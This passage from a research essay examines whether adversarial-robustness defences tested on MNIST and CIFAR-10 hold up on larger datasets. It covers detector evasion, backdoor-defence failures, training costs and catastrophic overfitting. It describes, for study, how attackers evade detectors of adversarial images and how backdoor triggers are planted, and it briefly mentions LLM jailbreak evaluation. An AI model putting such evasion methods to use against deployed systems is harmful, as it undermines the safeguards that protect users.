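| Extra class for adversarial images | Flags 98.5% from an unaware attacker; an informed one needs 10% more distortion | Flags 70%, with 40% false alarms; less than 5% more distortion |
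| Kernel density estimation | Informed attacker needs 86% more distortion | Altered image looks more normal than the original 80% of the time |
| Dropout randomization | Flags 75% from an unaware attacker; an informed one needs 80% more distortion | Flags 95%; about five times the distortion |

The first detector in the table uses principal component analysis, which rewrites each picture as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The patterns are ordered by how much the training pictures vary along them, and MNIST has 784 of them, as many as there are pixels in a picture. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed the detector, had found that the last patterns have far more weight in adversarial digits than in ordinary ones.

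Carlini and Wagner got the same result and then looked for the cause. Each MNIST digit sits in the middle of a larger black square, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 patterns consist mostly of these border pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training set. An ordinary attack slightly changes every pixel, including those on the border, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black. It was useless on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by leaving the last patterns unchanged.

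The black margin around MNIST digits is a dataset artefact, a regularity that comes from how people prepared the images rather than from what the images show. A researcher who uses only MNIST cannot easily tell an artefact from a general property of adversarial examples.

MNIST can also make a weak baseline look reasonable. Another team tested a defence that gives a network only the first few principal components of each digit. They used a simple fully connected network, which didn't seem an odd choice because it had 97% accuracy on MNIST. With 25 components, an attacker needed nearly three times as much distortion to fool the network as with all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network takes even more distortion to fool, without any defence. When Carlini and Wagner added the same reduction to a convolutional network, it brought no benefit.

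Kernel density estimation, the most effective of the ten on MNIST, compares an image with the training images of the class that the network assigns to it:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

One detector compares the network's last-hidden-layer output for an image with its outputs for training images of the class it assigned. It flags the image if too few of those outputs are close to the image's own. On MNIST, evading the detector raised the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice that something is wrong. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images usually had *more* close neighbours in the wrong class than the originals had in the right one. Carlini and Wagner think the detector is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier, which would explain the difference. Nearest-neighbour classification gets about 95%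 clean accuracy on MNIST, where handwritten sevens look much alike, but photographs of cats vary far more.

Carlini and Wagner use the ten cases to describe three ways that defences tested only on MNIST typically fail on CIFAR-10. Some cannot produce an accurate classifier on CIFAR-10. Others are useless and fail to detect even the one-step attack. The rest work to a degree but are weaker than the other defences in the study.

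### A defence that did better on the harder dataset

Dropout randomization is an exception to this pattern, because an attacker who didn't know about the detector did worse against it on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The detector runs the network about 30 times on the same image, each time with randomly chosen units switched off, and flags the image if the answers vary too much.

Even with knowledge of the detector, Carlini and Wagner's first attempt left it catching 60% of the altered images. They then fixed many random choices of which units to switch off, treated each choice as a separate network and searched for a change that fools all of them at once. This attack worked 98% of the time, but it raised the distortion by a factor of 1.8 on MNIST, from 2.05 to 3.68, and by a factor of about five on CIFAR-10, to 1.1.

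Carlini and Wagner attribute the large factor on CIFAR-10 to transferability, the tendency of images that fool one network to fool others too. An attack on a randomised network has to transfer between the network's many versions, and on CIFAR-10 a transferable adversarial image needs about four times the distortion of an ordinary one.

Whether dropout was better on CIFAR-10 depends on the measure. A distortion of 3.68 is close to visible on MNIST, while 1.1 on CIFAR-10 is still invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value changes by 13% of the range on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. A security engineer would call the defence a failure on CIFAR-10. A researcher looking for promising ideas might reasonably pay more attention to the factor of five, and Carlini and Wagner called randomization the most promising direction. Someone who had tested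 only on MNIST would have ranked dropout just behind kernel density estimation.

### Thresholds and centred digits

Adversarial training is a much stronger defence than any of these detectors, but its success on MNIST also owes something to the way the digits look. Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network and found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so instead of combining neighbouring pixels it rescaled one pixel and cut off low values:

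$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta)$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, an attack within a budget of 0.3 leaves the output for a black pixel at zero and can lower the output for a white pixel only from 0.5 to 0.2. The filter relies on nearly all MNIST pixels being black or white, so it is of little use on colour photographs.

The network learned these filters during training. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. But thresholding can provide substantial robustness on its own. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) rounded every pixel to black or white before passing images to an ordinary network, in both training and testing. At a budget of 0.3, this network kept 64% robust accuracy, compared with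 88% for the adversarially trained one and 0% for an ordinary network without rounding. The two studies do not explain why rounding worked and the hand-built features failed completely, but small differences in design evidently matter a great deal.

Threshold filters can also make a network look more robust than it is, because they can hide the gradients that PGD follows. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that networks with many of these filters are often vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. The link is loose, since some networks with more of these filters resisted such attacks better than others with fewer.

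*Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier, 2020) reports another artefact. The paper puts a layer in front of the network that adds random noise to each pixel, with the amount of noise at each position learned during training. On MNIST, the layer learned to add less noise in the middle of the image, where the digit always is. On CIFAR-10, the object can be anywhere, so the noise depended only on how bright each colour value was. The layer was still usable on CIFAR-10, but it could no longer exploit a predictable object position.

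### MNIST was not solved either

Schott and colleagues give a reason not to drop MNIST altogether, arguing that researchers had not solved it even though many dismissed it as too easy. They would consider it solved by a network with at least 99% clean accuracy whose adversarial examples also look ambiguous to people, such as a 4 bent halfway into a 9.

The table reports results for several networks under $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_0$ budgets, where $\ell_0$ counts the changed pixels. Each cell gives the median size of the smallest successful change, followed by the robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

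| Network | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$, budget 0.3 | $\ell_2$, budget 1.5 | $\ell_0$, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary, with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
| Mądry's, adversarially trained | 98.8% | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |
| Schott's | 99.0% | 0.23 / 8% | 2.3 / 80% | 22 / 78% |
| Schott's, with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 0.44 / 77% | 1.3 / 39% | 36 / 82% |

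Mądry's network is robust to the kind of change it was trained on and to little else. Changing four pixels typically fools it, which is fewer than it takes to fool a network with no defence. Schott's group also found random-looking noise that the network classified as a digit with high confidence. According to Schott and colleagues, the original paper reported a median $\ell_2$ distance to an adversarial example above 5 for this network, but they measured 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final decisions, not its gradients.

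Even the 88% depends partly on the choice of perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network was trained against changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy drops quickly for larger changes. At 0.35, Schott's network with rounded pixels would have scored well above it.

A single small dataset is enough to refute some general claims. For example, one counterexample on MNIST would refute the claim that adversarial training makes networks recognize digits as people do. Schwinn and his co-authors also call MNIST non-trivial under attack, although a very simple classifier can handle the clean images.

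A more ambitious reply is that a simple unsolved problem is a good place to look for general principles. Schott and colleagues' network is a fair test of this. It has a separate generative model for each digit, trained on images of that digit. To classify a picture, the program searches each model for the closest image it can generate, starting from the best of 8,000 random points, and picks the digit whose model fits the picture best. The idea is general and doesn't depend on MNIST's black margins. But in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the same design had a clean accuracy of only 54%, which is Carlini and Wagner's first pattern of failure. Schott and colleagues blame the simple implementation and suggest using better generative models. They may be right, but the MNIST result doesn't show how hard it would be to build them.

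### From CIFAR-10 to larger pictures

CIFAR-10 has neither a black margin nor near-binary pixels. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner considered it a reasonable test of security, but added that harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary as defences improved. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue that CIFAR-10 is not good enough, partly because of its low resolution, in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022).

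They attacked undefended networks and tried to catch the altered images with a simple detector. The detector uses a Fourier transform to split each picture into fine and coarse wave patterns, and a standard classifier decides from the strength of each pattern whether the picture was altered. To vary only the resolution, they used copies of ImageNet shrunk to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, with the same images and 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of images on which the attack both fooled the network and escaped the detector.

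| Attack | CIFAR-10 (32×32) | ImageNet at 32×32 | ImageNet at 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

PGD and AutoAttack become easier to detect as the images grow, and the trend continues at 128 pixels. The detector does little better than guessing at either size against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that works. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, and that results on small images may not generalise.

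The first conclusion is doubtful, because none of these attackers was trying to avoid the detector, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown that catching such attackers means little. RobustBench also measures whether *any* change within the budget fools the network, so an easily detected change still counts. The evidence on resolution is better, because the pictures and classes stay the same. But the table does not show a steady progression from small datasets to large ones. At 32×32, AutoAttack is harder to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but enlarging the pictures makes it easier to detect again, so the content of the pictures and their resolution have opposite effects.

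In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied resolution more broadly. They shrank high-resolution images step by step and, at each size, attacked many kinds of networks, including some with added robustness. Attacks on larger images needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this difference also shrank as the images grew.

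A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues seems to predict this. Suppose that an attacker may change an image of $n$ pixel values by a mean squared amount $\gamma$ per value. For an image from a class that the classifier assigns to less than half of all possible pictures, the probability that it is already misclassified or has an adversarial example within reach is at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

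where $U$ is the highest density of the class, a measure of how tightly its images cluster. If $U$ stays bounded, the subtracted term vanishes as $n$ grows, and almost every image becomes vulnerable. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy an exponentially shrinking share of the space as resolution rises. $U$ then grows exponentially too, and for small $\gamma$ the formula no longer guarantees anything. So larger pictures are easier to attack in practice, but nobody has a proven explanation. The cause could lie in the geometry, in the pictures or in the design of the networks. Until someone finds out, there is no reliable way to correct a score from 32×32 pictures for the effect of resolution.

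### Recent defences on larger datasets

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) presents a detector that matches or beats earlier ones against simple attacks on CIFAR-10, but does worse than an older method against stronger attacks on CIFAR-100. The paper attributes this to the detector having to estimate how a large number of features vary together, which becomes unstable with many classes. That is plausible, but the attacks changed along with the dataset, so either could be responsible.

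*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) trains image classifiers by reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning. The main experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, adding adversarial training to the method made it only marginally more robust. The paper suggests that settings chosen for CIFAR need adjusting for larger, more complex images. If so, the method may still work on such images with different settings, but a single run with the CIFAR settings cannot show whether it does.

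Other defences still work on larger datasets. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that its detector had the best overall results on full ImageNet against six attacks. The comparison omitted one rival because it needs a specially trained network, which the researchers had trained for CIFAR-10 but lacked the resources to train for ImageNet.

The largest comparison concerns a different threat, backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model during training so that a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, later produces the label the attacker wants. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defences. About 73% had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The reviewers then ran 15 of the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in more than 3,000 experiments.

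Most of the defences failed on ImageNet. Some left the backdoor working, some ruined the model's clean accuracy, and some did not finish within the time limit. PDB was among the best defences on MNIST, with about 99% clean accuracy and an attack success rate below 10%, but it failed completely on ImageNet. Metasift cut clean accuracy to about 12% on CIFAR-100, even when there was no backdoor to remove. But on ImageNet it kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80% and reduced the attack's success rate to 1% or less, which no other defence in the study managed.

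Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its published default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. Backdoor defences also work differently from defences against adversarial examples, so the failure rate should not be applied to the latter. The study still shows that researchers across a field can spend years testing on small datasets without noticing that most of their methods fail on large ones.

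The case against CIFAR-10 is weaker than the case against MNIST. Researchers can identify specific artefacts in MNIST and show how particular defences depend on them. The evidence against CIFAR-10 is a clear effect of resolution and several disappointing results on larger datasets, often obtained without adjusting the settings.

### What toy problems are good for

Some researchers defend toy problems for other reasons. Rando and colleagues point out that the old image classification problem is clearly defined, because the attacker wants a wrong label, may change each pixel by at most 8/255, and either succeeds or fails on each test image. Gradient-based programs also search for attacks automatically and do it better than people.

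Rando and colleagues contrast the well-defined image problem with attempts to make large language models produce harmful text. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker may type anything. People still find better attacks than automated methods do. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack has succeeded, and that judge also makes mistakes. Companies update their models without notice, so the same test may give a different result a month later. A decade of work has not solved even the image problem, and Rando and colleagues argue that a field that cannot make progress there has little hope with vaguer problems. They also present the opposing view, that researchers have moved on because they are finally tackling real security instead of a simplified substitute.

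This is a good argument for well-defined problems, whatever the size of the images. ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 is as well defined as MNIST with a budget of 0.3, and anyone with enough computing power can score both in the same way. Small datasets do make it easier to repeat an experiment many times. For example, a researcher can measure the effect of a single training image by retraining a CIFAR-10 model without it and comparing the two models, which is impractical with the largest models. Small datasets are therefore most useful for finding out why something happens, provided that someone later checks the explanation on other images.

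### If a defence fails on an easy dataset

Many researchers see no point in trying a defence on harder datasets if it fails on MNIST. They assume that every defence that works on hard datasets also works on easy ones. Metasift is a counterexample, at least with its default settings. Dropout randomization is a partial counterexample, because it increased the distortion by a smaller factor on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

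Whether a failure on a small dataset carries over to larger ones depends mostly on its cause. One of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study had originally been tested on ImageNet against an old and fairly weak attack. Its first stage caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tried their stronger attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 instead. On MNIST the first stage caught only 62%, with 37% false alarms, and the complete detector rejected 92% of ordinary digits. They did not repeat the test on ImageNet, but noted that others had found ImageNet classifiers even easier to attack. Their conclusion that the detector does not work seems sound, because the original test used too weak an attack, and a large dataset does not correct that.

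The same is true of a defence that merely hides its gradients. An attack that gets past it on MNIST will probably also work on photographs. A failure caused by too few images per class, unsuitable settings or low resolution is much weaker evidence about ImageNet, and a researcher who rejects a defence on those grounds may be rejecting a good one.

Success on MNIST warrants more suspicion than failure, because the dataset's artefacts mostly help the defender. A researcher can test whether a defence depends on some of them without using a larger dataset, by moving the digits off centre, filling the margin with faint noise or giving the strokes grey edges. If the defence stops working after such a change, it depended on the artefact, and no ImageNet run is needed to show this.

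## What adversarial training costs as datasets grow

According to the second premise, experiments on full ImageNet exceed most research budgets, because the attack multiplies a bill that is already high.

### The cost of one epoch

In each epoch, or pass through the training set, ordinary training runs the network forwards once on each batch of images to get its outputs and backwards once to get the gradients. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the signals between layers and the weights. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, an ordinary update takes about 3.

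Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass. The attack changes the image and leaves the weights alone, so its backward pass can skip the weight gradients and costs only about 1 unit. That makes 2 units per step. With $K$ steps, the cost relative to ordinary training is

$$\frac{3+2K}{3} = 1+\frac{2K}{3}$$

or about 7.7 for a ten-step attack. A program that computes the weight gradients anyway and throws them away spends 3 units per step, and the ratio becomes $K+1$, or 11 for ten steps.

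Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as ordinary training. Their figure includes the extra work required by a loss called TRADES, which compares the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered versions of each image. If one forward pass is one unit, the attack takes 20 units and computing the outputs on the unaltered image takes 1. The loss then adds 6 units for two forward passes and a backward pass of twice the usual size. The total is 27 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary update.

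Measured times fit this arithmetic. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports times for several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A method that uses one forward and one backward pass per update, like ordinary training, took 13.08 seconds per epoch. Training with a one-step attack took 25.36 seconds, and training with seven-step PGD took 104.94 seconds. These are 1.9 and 8.0 times as long, close to $K+1$.

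On MNIST, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) also models the time per epoch as a fixed amount plus a constant for each attack step. Based on its figures, an epoch would take about 13 seconds with three steps and 110 with the 40 steps customary on MNIST. The paper's proposed method uses no gradients with respect to the image and takes 12.7 seconds per epoch, so it saves time only when compared with training that uses three or more attack steps.

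### Images, pixels and networks

The number of pixels a network processes in one epoch is a rough measure of how training compute grows with the dataset. The table includes three smaller versions of ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of shrunken photographs, Imagenette has 10 easy classes, and ImageNet-100 has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Image size | Pixels per epoch (CIFAR-10 = 1) |
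|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 32×32 | 1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 64×64 | 8 |
| Imagenette | 9,469 | 224×224 | about 9 |
| ImageNet-100 | about 128,100 | 224×224 | about 126 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 224×224 | about 1,255 |

Full ImageNet has 25.6 times as many images as CIFAR-10, each with 49 times as many pixels. The attack multiplies the training compute for every dataset by the same factor, so the ratios between datasets stay the same.

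Pixel counts don't account for the size of the network, the number of epochs or the memory needed, which limits how many images fit on a graphics processor (GPU) at once. They can also overstate the difference in computation, because networks for large photographs usually shrink the picture in their first layers. Wong and colleagues trained for 15 epochs on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the same type of GPU. CIFAR-10 took 6.34 minutes on one GPU, and ImageNet took 12.14 hours on four. ImageNet therefore took about 460 times as much GPU time, well below the factor of 1,255 from pixel counts, even though its network was larger. This is partly because their ImageNet training began with smaller images.

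A more recent measurement also suggests that compute time per image grows more slowly than the number of pixels. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the time needed to prepare a small auxiliary network on one RTX 4090. Twenty passes over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 0.041 hours, and ten passes over 10,000 ImageNet images took 0.538 hours. Each ImageNet image therefore took about 2.6 times as long per pass as a CIFAR-10 image. Start-up time probably accounts for much of the total in such short runs, so the ratio would be higher in a full training run.

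### GPU hours on ImageNet

Early adversarial training on ImageNet required more compute than most laboratories had. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) used a 30-step attack and trained a ResNet-50 on 64 V100 GPUs for 92 hours, which is 5,888 GPU hours. A ResNet-152 took 128 GPUs and 94 hours, or about 12,000 GPU hours. The method also chooses a separate perturbation budget for each image, which requires extra attacks, so plain adversarial training would have needed somewhat less compute.

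A few months later, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in only about 49 GPU hours, but they used a one-step attack and a short schedule. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) put the compute for training very large models on a billion images at thousands of GPU days.

A single fast run on ImageNet is therefore affordable for almost any research group. Comparing methods takes many runs, though. Suppose a group wants to compare ten methods with a ten-step attack, training each one three times to average out chance. Scaling up Wong's times by $K+1$ gives these rough totals for 30 runs of 15 epochs:

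| Dataset | GPU hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | under 5 hours |
| ImageNet-100 | 800 | about 8 days |
| ImageNet | 8,000 | about 83 days |

Newer GPUs are faster than the 2080 Ti cards these estimates are based on, but many researchers also train for far more than 15 epochs. A group with one four-GPU machine could run this comparison on ImageNet-100 but would struggle on full ImageNet, while a well-funded company could run it on either.

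### Fewer attack steps

The simplest way to reduce compute is to take fewer attack steps. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains several specialised copies of a network and periodically merges their weights. It uses ten PGD steps on the CIFAR datasets but only three on ImageNet. By the formula above, this cuts the compute for an adversarial epoch from 7.7 to 3 times that of an ordinary one. But it also doubles the number of epochs on ImageNet, so the total saving is only about a fifth.

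Stopping at three steps probably reduces robustness only slightly at ImageNet's usual budget of 4/255. Wang, Li and colleagues tried one, two and three steps in the final stage of training a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was 50.6%, 52.3% and 52.5%, respectively. They did not try ten steps, but the third step added only 0.2 percentage points.

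Even with three steps, the computation required probably limited which methods *Generalist++* could compare. The paper tests its method against 12 other training methods on the CIFAR datasets, but only against standard adversarial training on ImageNet. It notes that adversarial training at ImageNet scale remains limited because of the computation involved. The new method beats standard adversarial training on ImageNet, but the results don't show whether it would beat the other eleven methods there.

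### Free and fast adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, each backward pass in the attack computes gradients only for the image, though it could also compute them for the weights with little extra work. The method in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) computes both in a single backward pass, updates the image and the weights together, and repeats this $m$ times on the same batch before moving to the next. It also divides the number of epochs by $m$, so the total compute stays close to that of ordinary non-adversarial training.

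The drawback of free training is that the network trains on the same batch several times in a row and makes fewer passes through the whole dataset. It also saves less time than it first seemed to. On Wong's hardware, the published code for seven-step PGD took 4,966 minutes on CIFAR-10, and the code for free training took 674. Wong and colleagues then gave both methods a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once during training, which greatly reduces the number of epochs needed. With these changes, both reached 45% robust accuracy in about 17.5 minutes.

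Fast adversarial training attacks each image with a single step. It starts from a random change within the budget, takes a step of 1.25 times the budget in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result to the budget. An epoch takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in just over six minutes.

They describe fast training as being as effective as training with PGD, but their own results are less favourable. With the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD reached 50.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the best one-step version reached 46.06%. The gap looks larger on ImageNet in the tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues:

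| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fast | 55.62% | 26.24% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Fast | 58.48% | 28.10% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Standard adversarial | 68.46% | 38.14% |

Some of this difference may come from the fast recipe's short schedule rather than its single attack step. Either way, a researcher who only has enough compute for fast training on ImageNet gets a network clearly weaker than the ones other groups will compare it with.

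### Catastrophic overfitting

Fast training can also fail completely, with robust accuracy against PGD suddenly dropping to around zero while the network still resists the one-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Small changes to the training settings can trigger it. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, a step of 10/255 from a random start gave 46.06% robust accuracy, but a step of 16/255 gave 0%. Starting from the unaltered image also gave 0%.

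In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the fixed length of the attack step. If every training attack lands at the same distance from the original image, the network can learn to classify images correctly at that distance but not at shorter ones. They tested a collapsed network with one-step attacks of different lengths. It resisted a step of 6/255 but often failed at 2/255, although the smaller change should be easier to resist.

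To fix this, they vary the step length at random, up to a maximum that depends on how close to linear the loss surface is. The program measures this by comparing the gradients at the start and end of the step. Training requires both gradients anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. In one run, a closely related warning measure that they propose began to fall about 50 batches before the network's accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from its accuracy under the one-step attack.

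In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) looked at the network's weights. In one CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. To see what happened during such a collapse, Pan repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

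Pan also kept a moving average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving step by step from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness. Because the loss changed so little, training did not move the weights back. A test that uses little compute can also miss the collapse. Measured robust accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack, while a ten-step attack broke the network.

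To prevent collapse, Pan tests the network's robustness with ten-step PGD after every epoch and, if it has dropped too far, replaces the weights with their moving average. Pan's fast method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this safeguard and in none with it. On CIFAR-100, the safeguarded version reached 27.15% robust accuracy, slightly more than a multi-step method that uses roughly twice the compute. The safeguard does not work for the simplest one-step training, because the moving average eventually drifts as well.

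Catastrophic overfitting makes fast training a risky way to compare other methods. If one of two defences collapses, the result may depend more on the step length or random seed than on the defences. Teymourian's group also point out that several remedies need tuning for each dataset and network, and the extra runs offset some of the time saved. The largest dataset in Pan's tests was Tiny ImageNet, so relying on the guard for full ImageNet means assuming that results on smaller images carry over.

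### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to reduce computation is to attack only part of each batch. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack a quarter of the images and leave the rest unaltered. Their more successful version favours borderline images, for which the network's score for the correct label is close to its highest score for any other label.

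By the cost formula, this should cut training time by more than half. On CIFAR-10, the measured time fell by 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, although the paper calls this nearly a twofold reduction. Robust accuracy was 40.25%, compared with 38.02% when the program attacked every image and 30.23% when it picked a quarter at random.

The choice of images evidently matters, but there are two reasons for caution. The fully attacked network is a weak baseline, since Wong's comparable network scored above 50% against a similar attack. The attack may also have been too weak, since the undefended network kept 11.55% robust accuracy under 40 steps, where such networks usually drop to zero. Ye and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

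A researcher can avoid most of the training by starting from a published robust network. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, freezes the weights of such networks and replaces only the last stage, which turns the network's internal features into a label. The new stage chooses a label by comparing distances to typical examples of each class. Wang trains it on 10,000 ImageNet images, ten per class and less than 1% of the training set, because generating adversarial examples takes a lot of computation. Robust accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points on four published networks.

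This works only for defences that can be added to a finished network. A new training method or architecture still requires training a network from scratch. The added stage also hides gradients, much as MeanSparse does, and Wang had to design an attack with smooth substitute models to test it. Gains of about two points could still disappear under a better attack.

Testing also takes a lot of computation, so most researchers attack only a sample of the test images. Kai Wang, both of the larger Wang teams and RobustBench all use 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The Square Attack in AutoAttack can try each image up to 5,000 times. If half of the 50,000 images survived the attacks before it, it could need 125 million forward passes, as much computation as about 32 ordinary epochs of ImageNet training. With 5,000 images, the figure drops to about three epochs. The smaller sample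 increases the sampling error, which matters when two methods score almost the same.

### Small images can be expensive

Adversarial training on a small dataset can still require a lot of computation. In an extreme case, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images to train their leading CIFAR-10 network. The network processed 500 million images, counting repeats, which is as many as in 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 epochs. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

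For comparison, the best ImageNet network before Wang, Li and colleagues' work took about $4\times10^{19}$ operations by their count. That count appears to cover only forward passes, so the true figure is probably several times higher. Even so, Bartoldson's CIFAR-10 network needed several times as much computation, although the ImageNet network processed about 38 times as many pixels during training. The difference comes from the CIFAR-10 network's size. It is a WideResNet with 94 layers, each 16 times the usual width, so it does a great deal of computation on every 32×32 image.

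The full study took 238 training runs and more than $10^{22}$ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about $10^{30}$ operations with current methods, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs. They also found that, with the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record, set by a 267-million-parameter network, by about one percentage point because it trained on more images.

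Someone who wants the top score on CIFAR-10 may therefore need more computing power than someone who trains a good network on ImageNet. But researchers can compare two training methods without aiming for a top score, by using each to train the same modest network for the same number of epochs. The smaller dataset then requires much less computing power.

### Going straight to full scale

If scale matters so much, researchers could skip intermediate datasets and pool their resources for a few very large experiments. The best evidence for this view comes from Wang, Li and colleagues, who trained a billion-parameter vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. On ImageNet, it reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, which was 11.4 percentage points above the previous best network in their comparison. Its robustness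 to $\ell_2$ attacks also improved by 14.2 points, although they had trained it only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

They made this practical by dividing the training into two stages. In the first and much longer stage, the network trains on shrunken images with a weak attack. In the second, it trains briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. They tested this on ordinary ImageNet with a smaller transformer. Shrinking the images from 224×224 to 112×112 in the first stage cut computation by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

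The largest run still took about 15 times as much computation as the previous best network. By their estimate, it would have taken more than 300 times as much without the two-stage schedule. They could not easily use the schedule for the Swin transformer, because small inputs leave its last layers with a grid smaller than the window it needs.

Some results at this scale would have been hard to predict from smaller experiments:

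| Training data | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet and 400 million web images | 62.2% | 58.5% |

The figures are robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. ConvNeXt scored higher on ImageNet alone, but the transformer scored almost four points higher with the web images. Both networks were also larger in the second row, so the extra data may not be the only cause. In another test, a larger transformer did slightly worse than a smaller one on ImageNet but better with a larger dataset and longer training. If the goal is to build the most robust system possible, a ranking from full ImageNet can be as misleading as one from CIFAR-10.

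Later work shows that adversarial training of a large model does not always require a large cluster. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) made a vision-language model with 20 billion parameters more robust on a single machine with four H100 GPUs. The researchers fine-tuned an existing model for 9,000 updates with a two-step attack, using only 24 images per batch, partly because the model's internal representations are large. They tested it on only 200 images and repeated the evaluation 30 times to reduce noise. Like the other ways of reusing a finished model, this provides little evidence about which method would work best when training from scratch.

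Researchers who go straight to full scale also still have to decide what to run there. Wang, Li and colleagues chose the image sizes and attack strengths for their billion-parameter models by using ordinary ImageNet as an intermediate dataset. They compared the options on it with a much smaller transformer, whose standard training run took less than 1% of the computation of the final run.

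## Criteria for selecting a benchmark dataset

A budget rules out some datasets but rarely leaves only one. Some of the fullest accounts of the other criteria come from contest organisers, who have to expect entrants to exploit any weakness in the data.

### Familiar tasks, unseen images

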